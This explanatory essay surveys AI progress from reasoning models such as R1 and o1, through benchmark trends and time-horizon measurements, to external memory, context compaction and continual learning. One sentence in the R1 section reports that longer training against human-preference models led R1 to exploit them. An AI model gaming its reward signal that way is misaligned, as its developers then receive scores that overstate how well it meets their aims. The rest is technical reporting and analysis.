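During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a test for the strongest high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the majority answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, although no reward depended on length. R1-Zero increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, and at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. When the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt after 8,200 training steps, length and accuracy jumped.

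However, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning and was poor at general writing. The team therefore trained R1 from the same base model in several stages.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating (programming) | AlpacaEval (general requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
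| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| After training on 800,000 selected examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| Finished R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

The readable examples came largely from R1-Zero's own correct solutions, which DeepSeek had filtered and tidied up. R1-Zero had developed its mathematical skill over millions of attempts, but a few thousand of these examples were enough to lift the base model to 59.0%, most of the way to R1-Zero's level.

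In the final stage of its training, R1 also learned from models that predict human preferences. The team used these only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led R1 to exploit them. On software engineering, R1 was not much better than DeepSeek's ordinary model. Testing a change to a large program takes a long time, so the team had done little reinforcement learning on such work.

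### o1 and the models that followed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. The scores below are for a single attempt.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 11th | 62nd | 89th |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
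| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, both for compute in reinforcement learning and for compute spent on answering. Sampling 64 answers and taking the most common one raised it to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. A version with extra training in programming reached the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem it would have passed the threshold for a gold medal. The gains did not extend to everything. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some language tasks.

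Other companies caught up quickly. These release dates and scores come from Epoch AI's data for its capabilities index, on which the 2024 versions of GPT-4o score between 128 and 130.

| Model | Developer | Release | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 135.2 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 139.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 21 January 2025 | 135.9 |
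| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 141.6 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 146.8 |

Within five and a half months of o1-preview's release, three competitors had released reasoning models that scored at least as high, but release dates don't show when the work began. DeepSeek had built an earlier version of R1 on an older base model and used it to help train DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024. Several laboratories were probably working on the idea before o1 appeared, so copying only partly explains how soon these models followed.

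### A gain of about ten

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models as a function of pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve matched o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about 9. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of roughly 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the original model.

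Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of better training from that of longer answers. Each contributed a factor of roughly 3, or about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

A compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, so it omits the large increase in compute used to generate answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended reasoning, and extended reasoning multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. The tenfold saving in training compute therefore came with answers that were perhaps 20 to 60 times as long. That trade-off is worthwhile for a hard mathematics problem but may not be for a routine question.

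Ho and Berg thought the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. In later experiments, Gundlach's team estimated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at several hundredfold for 2023 compute budgets, which would make the transformer's gain the larger one. The two estimates are hard to compare because Gundlach's team measured average error on text, while Ho and Berg used scores on maths and science tests. Ho and Berg also had few data points and had to extrapolate to amounts of pretraining that no one had attempted.

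The gain was broad but uneven. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken and another on creative fiction.

OpenAI later relied on this approach for its main model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 nevertheless scores 150 on the index, versus 137 for GPT-4.5.

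### Testing for an acceleration

A tenfold gain could be a one-time jump or the start of faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tried to distinguish the two using four measures: its capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of maths tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. It repeatedly fitted each curve to the data up to a given date and measured how well the curve predicted the next six months.

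Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. However, several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the data do not establish the shape or exact rate of growth.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily miss a real change.

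Epoch AI separately estimated that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon 40% faster in October 2024. The October date fits o1's release well, but the April date is five months too early. The fit may be imprecise, particularly if it allows the line to change slope but not to jump, since a later jump would then make the change in slope appear earlier. Progress from something other than reasoning training may also have sped up first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not usually counted as a reasoning model, scored 130.0 in June 2024, up from 127.3 for the best GPT-4 version that April. Over the previous 13 months, OpenAI's best score had risen by only 1.5 points. These differences are only a hint, because the uncertainty in each score is several times larger.

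### What else changed at the same time

Epoch AI points out that, within the same few months of 2024, developers began to use more compute for answering, more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and written reasoning. Comparing reasoning models with other models therefore captures the combined effect of all three changes. The changes may also differ in how easily their gains can continue. If much of the gain came from longer answers, continuing it would require ever more expensive answers, whereas a model keeps the benefits of better training at no extra cost per token. Ho and Berg found an even split between the two, which suggests that both mattered at the start, but their result comes from one pair of models.

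The three measures that sped up depend heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs are messier, and models do considerably worse when people judge their work as a whole. The acceleration on these tests is real, but it may overstate the change in work without a clear right answer.

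METR's trend also depends on which tasks it uses. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated how long the time horizon takes to double:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

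A doubling every 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, and one every 89 days means about 17 times. METR cautions that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those.

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

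Models crossed this easy stretch just as reasoning models arrived. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling roughly every 80 days. From o3 in April 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, it rose from 121 to 320 minutes, doubling roughly every 160 days. Each comparison uses only two noisy measurements, but they suggest that a good part of the speed-up in this measure came from the uneven difficulty of the tasks, and that a smaller acceleration remains after allowing for it. Epoch's capabilities index does not depend on human working times, so this objection does not apply to it.

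### Warnings before o1

The techniques behind o1 were already public. By 2023 OpenAI had used a second model to check solutions to maths problems and had trained GPT-4 on correct solutions it had generated. AlphaGo had already shown the power of reinforcement learning in a game with a clear winner. According to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, many leading laboratories had long hoped to combine that kind of learning with language models.

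On the day OpenAI released o1, Jason Rute found it very similar to what already worked in formal theorem proving, where programs search for proofs and improve through reinforcement learning. He was replying to van Doorn (2024) in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, a thread on a forum for users of the proof checker Lean. A month earlier, as LifeArchitect.ai's *o1* (2024) notes, researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley had published a paper on extra computation at answer time. They found that it could let a small model beat one 14 times as large on problems the small model could already sometimes solve.

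Leaks also gave some indication of the timing. In November 2023 Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which could solve school-level maths problems and was considered a major advance by some employees. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the work continued under the name Strawberry. An attentive reader therefore had up to ten months' notice that OpenAI was working on reasoning and took it seriously. Readers could not tell from the reports how well it would work, and could reasonably have discounted them, since many promising laboratory projects come to little.

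The size of the effect was the main surprise, even after o1 was public. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, and Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that its results were well beyond what people had anticipated, although the model seemed less impressive when it was released the following year.

### Forecasts of Olympiad gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad provides a cleaner test, because several people had estimated AI's chances of winning gold years in advance. Contestants have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six difficult problems. In early 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a large panel. Forecasters with strong records gave 2.3%, and subject experts gave 8.6%.

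In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each system solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

All four forecasts had given this a low probability. The result favours Yudkowsky's number over Christiano's by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence for preferring his general view of AI progress over Christiano's. It favours Yudkowsky's number over the skilled forecasters' by a factor of seven. The forecasters on the panel had probably relied on past rates of progress, and most answered after Minerva had exceeded the forecasts for the MATH benchmark.

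The forecast was much easier by the summer of 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points at the Olympiad, one short of gold, though they needed up to three days for some problems. Given that result and o1, gold in 2025 was a modest extrapolation. It was less obvious that a general language model would win gold without a formal proof checker, because a written proof has no final number to compare with a known answer. Ho and Berg report that OpenAI had developed general techniques for training on work that is hard to verify.

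### Expecting too much from 2025

Other people expected too much progress. At the start of 2025 it was plausible to argue that reinforcement learning had barely begun to scale, and that scaling it up rapidly would bring a burst of progress in programming, where answers are easy to check. Greenblatt had found this argument reasonably compelling (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far*, 2025). It might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours.

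Progress in 2025 was still fast. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, but thought the data could also fit a one-time jump from o3 followed by a return to the usual pace. He lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He argued that most ways this could happen before 2028 would now need a breakthrough that broke the existing trend.

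Later measurements make the error look smaller. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose to 214 minutes (about 3.6 hours). Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February 2026, passing the eight-hour mark about six months later than the fast scenario had suggested, which is a small error by the standards of this field. In early 2025, Greenblatt had foreseen the method but mainly misjudged how quickly laboratories could turn more reinforcement learning into better models.

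### Whether the faster trend faded

There was good reason to expect the acceleration to be temporary. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* noted that OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's. A laboratory can repeat such an increase only while reasoning training is a small part of its total training compute. If it starts at 1% of the compute used in the largest training runs, two more tenfold increases bring it to 100%. After that it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year. Epoch thought reasoning training could reach this limit within about a year and that progress might then slow.

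*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put the current doubling time for models' time horizons at about three and a half months and similarly predicted a return to the old seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave models with time horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, and this jump in level would remain after growth returned to its old rate.

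The first data from 2026 pointed the other way. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The best model then stood at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after that model, reached 12 hours, which was already more than half of the predicted increase when measured in doublings. By March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, considered the forecast much too conservative.

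The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the collection were hard enough for the model. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* also noticed that the horizon for 80% reliability, unlike the 50% horizon, rose quickly until o3 and then apparently returned to its earlier slope, with Opus 4.6 close to the line. The predicted slowdown would look like this, but METR has generally found similar trends at both levels of reliability, and noise in the newest 50% estimates could explain the difference.

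By May 2026 the strongest models had become too capable for the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities have become harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

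So the predicted slowdown had not clearly appeared on checkable tasks by late 2026. But gains from other sources could have hidden a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss had started to fall faster, and progress on Anthropic's internal index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the speed-up at Anthropic but had no decisive evidence for this.

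Records of everyday work suggest much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how researchers at OpenAI and Google use the same models. At 80% reliability, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. However, the benchmark estimates were themselves converted from Epoch's index, and some real research tasks may be impossible for anyone. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach 80% reliability. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a large gap between the benchmark estimates and the internal figures, but they are a less natural explanation for the slow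 growth over those four months.

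## Memory kept outside the weights: long contexts, notes and retrieval

A model with fixed weights can keep what it learns during a job only in its context window or in files it can reopen. This particularly limits AI agents, which use tools to work through long tasks and can produce several hundred thousand tokens in a single run. Since 2022, developers have made long contexts far cheaper and built ways for models to summarise, store and search whatever no longer fits. The improvement came from many separate steps, none of which stands out as the transformer does in network design.

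### Why long contexts are expensive

The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. For 1,000 tokens, each attention head in each layer makes about 500,000 comparisons between queries and keys. For a million tokens, it makes about 500 billion.

Long contexts also take up memory. To write a new token, the model reuses the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so it stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again each time. Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and 2 bytes per number:

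80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

This cache takes up about 328 kilobytes per token, while the token's text would fill only a few bytes on disk. A million tokens need 328 gigabytes, more than four of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold, even without the model's weights. Every conversation needs its own cache, and with ordinary attention the model reads all of it for each token it writes.

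### Cheaper attention

Early implementations of attention stored the full table of scores between queries and keys. For a million tokens, that table has 10¹² entries in every head. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes the same result without storing the table. It loads small blocks of keys and values into the chip's fastest memory and keeps running totals.

The earlier example, "the dog barked", shows why this works. The exponentials of the three scores were 1.00, 7.39 and 2.72, so their running total is 1.00, then 8.39, then 11.11. The running sum of the values, each multiplied by its exponential, is (1, 1), then (74.9, 1), then (74.9, 28.2). Dividing the last sum by 11.11 gives (6.74, 2.54), the same output as before. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains that the real algorithm also tracks the largest score so far, to keep the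 exponentials from becoming too large. The number of operations still grows with the square of the length, but *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the memory needed grows only in proportion to the length.

FlashAttention leaves the key-value cache the same size. One way to shrink it is to let several query heads share one set of keys and values. If the model in the example has 64 query heads per layer, giving each head its own set would take 2.6 megabytes of cache per token. With eight heads sharing each set, the cache takes the 328 kilobytes per token calculated above.

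DeepSeek shrank the cache further in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Some layers merge the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries, and each query then uses only the entries that seem most relevant. Other layers compress the text more heavily and use every entry. The model also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much compute per token and 10% as much cache as DeepSeek's previous model. Its cache is about 2% the size of a cache with the heads in the example.

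Later in 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a model that shares stored keys and values between layers and keeps them as 4-bit numbers. Its cache takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than the cache of DeepSeek's first model, which was slightly larger than the example's. A million tokens take 0.9 gigabytes, plus a small fixed amount of memory for the most recent tokens. Extending the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the compute for each new token by only a quarter. The first model appeared in late 2023, so the cache per token has shrunk almost ninefold a year on average.

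DeepSeek reports that the new model also performs better than V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. But the new model has almost twice as many weights and was trained on more data, so the comparison does not show how much the compression reduces quality.

A text that fits in the context window can still be too long for the model to use well. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy fell as inputs grew, well before they reached its limit of 272,000 tokens, an effect researchers call context rot. GPT-5 could find a single hidden phrase in a long text, but it did much worse when the answer depended on most of the lines.

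### When the window fills up

Most coding agents use compaction when the context window is nearly full. At about 90 to 95% of the limit, the program that runs the agent prompts the model to summarise its work so far. It then discards the old context and starts a new one from the summary.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how much compaction harms performance on long tasks such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding existing programs. Triggering compaction at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 raised the number of compactions per run for the GPT models from at most about two to between 15 and 28. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, but the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers. The study covered only three papers and two programs, with two runs each,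 so it could have missed moderate effects.

The summaries lost rules much more often than progress. In the rebuilding task, the agent must not copy the original program, use the internet or build its version around the original. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In records of real users' sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can inspect its half-finished program on disk, but the rules may exist only in the conversation.

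Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *CompAct-Bench*. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted a successful run partway through, and had another model compress the run's history to a tenth of its length. The agent then had to finish the task within the number of steps the original run had left. It succeeded 56.7% of the time on average across 12 summarising models, and 68.5% of the time with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12.

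| Point of interruption | Web research | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way through | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% |

Later interruptions hurt web research agents because their findings existed only in the discarded context, while programming agents had more finished code to continue from. At the 25% mark, programming agents did about as well with no summary as with one. When a summary left out information, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps. Other summaries presented a tentative finding as settled, which led the agent to stop too early.

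These figures overstate the harm in ordinary use. The step limit came from one successful run, so a slightly longer route counted as a failure. The programming histories averaged only 8,800 tokens, which no current agent would need to compress. Both studies still show that compaction does little damage when the work itself is on disk and much more when the summary is the only record.

Several groups are trying to improve compaction. Cabral (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, lets models decide when and what to compress. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT 6.1's score on a document research test rose from 21% to 56%. *CompactionRL* (2026) makes compaction part of reinforcement learning, so models practise working across several context windows. Zhu (2026), in *REMORY*, adds a short sequence of learned vectors to the written summary to preserve details the text omits. On a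 test of summarising long documents, this method scored almost as well as using the full text, with 5.2% as many input positions.

### Keeping everything and searching it

Text takes little space to store, so an agent doesn't have to decide in advance what to forget. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) saved an agent's complete history as plain text and gave the model a tool that finds every passage matching a pattern. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, with this method and with four alternatives. Searching the full history scored 95 to 97% on a test called ContextBench, compared with at most 21% for methods that discard information. On research sessions with several questions, it beat a summary-based method by only 8.8 points.

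Salle and colleagues tried something similar, saving the full context to disk before each compaction, but found no benefit. The results most likely differ because Yang and colleagues trained their model to use the search tool and tested it on details that a summary would lose.

A complete record can also mislead. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, cites an experiment in which facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. A search finds the old entry as easily as the new one, so the agent still has to work out which is true.

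### Recursive language models

Summaries and searches both work poorly when an answer depends on almost everything in a long text. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab designed recursive language models for this case:

1. A program stores the whole input as a variable in a Python environment and gives the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words.
2. The model writes code that inspects the text or cuts it into pieces.
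3. The code can call a language model on each piece, thousands of times if necessary, and store the answers in further variables.
4. The model sees only a short extract of any output and continues until it has assembled a final answer.

Each call works on a small piece of text, so neither the input nor the answer has to fit in one window. The table shows scores for GPT-5, with GPT-5-mini handling the calls on the pieces. OpenCode, the coding agent in the fourth column, also uses GPT-5 and can search the input as a file.

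| Task and length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | Coding agent with files | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research in 1,000 documents (6–11 million) | 0, too long | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| Questions about program code (23,000–4.2 million) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Totals over a whole text (131,000) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing all pairs of entries (32,000) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

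On research tasks and questions about code, an ordinary coding agent did just as well, so storing the input outside the context window accounts for most of the gain. Recursion made a large difference only on the last task, even though that task's input fits easily in GPT-5's window. Allowing three levels of calls raised the score on that task to 76.0. The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries.

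The method also depends on how well the model writes code. Qwen3-Coder made more programming errors than GPT-5, and deeper recursion lowered several of its scores. The average cost was similar to that of other methods, but a few runs were expensive when the model had difficulty finding an answer.

Like chain-of-thought prompting, recursion improved existing models without changing their weights. Training can improve the results further. A model with 8 billion weights improved by a median of 28% across the four tests after learning from 1,000 recorded examples on unrelated tasks.

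### Tests of long-term memory

LongMemEval is a widely used test of whether an assistant can answer questions about past conversations. Each of its 500 questions comes with a history of roughly 40 to 60 chats. One question is how many different doctors the user has visited, and the answer is spread over three chats that mention a family doctor, an ear, nose and throat specialist, and a dermatologist. A system normally searches the history and passes the most relevant chats to a language model, which answers the question.

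The best systems now score close to the maximum. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, got 479 and 475 answers right in two runs with Claude Opus as the answering model, and a rival system called Chronos reported 478. The order at the top means little, because marking the same answers again changed three verdicts. With the same retrieved chats, scores ranged from 93 to 479 depending on the answering model and its set-up. Chanhnourack's full search system got only 20 more questions right than a simple search that returned ten chats. *Memanto* (2026) warns that, as context windows grow, such tests increasingly measure how well the model reasons rather than how well its memory works. The standard history is only about 115,000 tokens, so many current models could read all of it.

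Developers also publish their own scores. On its page for *Muse Glimmer*, a model with 30 billion weights, Meta claims scores of 65.1 on BEAM, a test of memory for long chats, and 80.0 on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. Meta used a version of BEAM with histories of about 128,000 tokens, so a good score is weak evidence about memory over months of work.

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of whether a system can learn what an experienced colleague would know about a workplace. Its 451 questions concern an online shop, its administration pages, a forum and a suite of office software. To answer them, the system draws on up to about 500 records of agents at work there, or 115 million tokens. Ordinary retrieval, which looks for passages similar in meaning to the question, scored 48.5%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4-mini and searching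 the records as files, scored 69.3%, or 72.5% with written guidance on how to search. Codex took about two to three minutes per question, whereas ordinary retrieval took less than a second.

### Whether external memory is enough

On one view, these methods will suffice for most work without any theoretical advance in memory. After each task, an agent adds a few short notes to a list that always stays in its context window and saves detailed documentation on disk. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and the agent reserves half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the list has room for 50 days of notes. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day, the list has room for more than a year. By then a newer model will probably have taken over the notes and shortened them.

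Developers could also train models to write better notes. They would give the notes to a fresh copy of the model, score that copy on similar and unrelated tasks, and subtract a penalty for the notes' length. Supporters of this view add that people need to change their long-term memory because they can hold only a few things in mind at once, and that a model has less need to change its own because its context can hold several novels' worth of text.

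The main objection is that notes record facts better than they convey skill. R1-Zero became good at competition mathematics through changes to its weights over millions of attempts, and it is hard to imagine notes replacing that training. Most memory tests do not address this objection. *Beyond Recall* (2026) observes that every correct answer in LongMemEval is a fact that someone stated in the conversation, so the test does not measure whether a system has learned how a person thinks.

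In one LongMemEval-V2 experiment, Wu and colleagues gave Codex only the records that contained the answers, so it did not have to find them. It correctly answered 98.6% of questions about fixed details and 81.5% of those about procedures, but 51.7% of those about recurring problems that an experienced worker would recognise. Better retrieval could not have closed that gap. However, the model was small, and the questions about recurring problems were harder in form, since each described a colleague's problem and included a screenshot. A stronger model might recognise the problems from the same records.

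Text can also draw out skills a model already has. Eight worked examples in the prompt roughly tripled PaLM's score on school maths problems. So the disagreement is largely about how much work requires skills missing from the weights, rather than facts about a particular employer or project. Notes on one company's accounts may be all a model needs if it already knows how to do accounting, but notes probably won't be enough for an unfamiliar craft with little written about it.

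Models with fixed weights have already produced groundbreaking mathematics, so at least some discoveries do not require the weights to change during use. This counts against a related objection, that notes can't support discovery because a model with fixed weights brings the same habits to them every time, while a scientist who works on a problem for years gradually comes to see it differently. None of these memory tests covers the more demanding case of research that builds on its own results for years.

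### Would gradual progress surprise anyone?

Most of this progress would not show up as a jump on the usual charts. Compressing the key-value cache mainly saves compute when running a model, not when training it, so it adds little to a compute-equivalent gain. An agent's notes do not affect pretraining loss. Better memory within a task does lengthen time horizons, but that improvement is already part of the trend, so extending the trend includes it without predicting a particular method. Since METR's tasks are self-contained, an agent that remembered a whole year at one company would do no better on them. Better memory between tasks could therefore change workplaces before it affected these measurements.

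Steady improvement can still have sudden effects. Suppose each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given rule, independently of the others. The rule then has a 35% chance of surviving ten summaries. If each summary's chance of keeping it rises to 99%, the rule has a 90% chance of surviving all ten, and an employer might then let the agent work unattended for days. The losses that Salle and colleagues measured slowed after the first summary, so they were not independent, but small gains in the reliability of each step can still greatly improve the odds of completing a long chain of steps that must all go right.

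Performance on particular tasks can also improve abruptly. GPT-5, for example, became much better at comparing pairs of entries when it could call other models on parts of a text. The methods were familiar, and a forecaster could reasonably have expected something like them to help. If external memory turns out to be enough, the most likely surprise is how soon agents can take over certain long-running jobs, even if the overall trend shows little sign of a break.

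## Models that keep learning after deployment

A model that depends on notes and searchable files has the same weights after a year of use as on its first day. Continual learning would store the model's experience in its weights, without losing what it learned before. Many researchers list this first among the abilities current AI lacks. Google, Meta and several university groups have published promising methods since the end of 2024, but they tested them on models far smaller than the leading ones.

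### How a second task erases the first

Training a network on new material tends to make it worse at what it could already do. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. Task A is to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), which the network already does. Task B is to answer 3 for the input (1, 0), but the network answers 1.

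Training on task B raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂'s input is zero and so it has no effect on the answer. The network now solves task B, but its answer to task A has become 3 + 1 = 4. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of 3 and −1 would solve them, but training on task B alone doesn't move w₂ towards −1. Alternating between the two tasks during training would find that solution.

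This alternation, called replay, is the most popular remedy. But the amount of old material to rehearse keeps growing, and people who adapt a model often lack its original training data.

Elastic weight consolidation (2017) instead adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. In the example, both weights matter equally to task A. If the penalty counts as much as the error on task B, training stops at w₁ = 2, where both answers are off by 1. The penalty reduces forgetting by reducing learning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, also forgets less and learns less than ordinary training.

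Large language models still forget what they have learned when they are trained further. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites experiments in which models lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning continued. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost more. They may have had more to lose, and the range is too narrow to infer much about models a hundred times larger.

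Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different parts of models during training and found that much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings, the weights that give each possible next token its score. The affected tokens were those that rarely appeared in the new text. Their models had 160 million to 12 billion weights. A one-line change to the optimiser removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable set-ups, without reducing new learning. This is a large effect for such a small change, but about a third or more of the forgetting remained.

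### Changing only a few memory slots

Forgetting would matter less if separate pieces of knowledge used separate weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them with a memory layer, which replaces one of the feedforward networks between attention layers. The memory layer has a million slots, each with a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys, picks the 32 best matches in each of four heads, and returns a weighted sum of their values. This resembles attention, except that the keys and values are weights that training can change.

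Updating every slot that a new fact activates still caused forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The team therefore scored the slots with a formula from document search:

score = (slot's share of current accesses) × ln((B + 1)/(b + 1))

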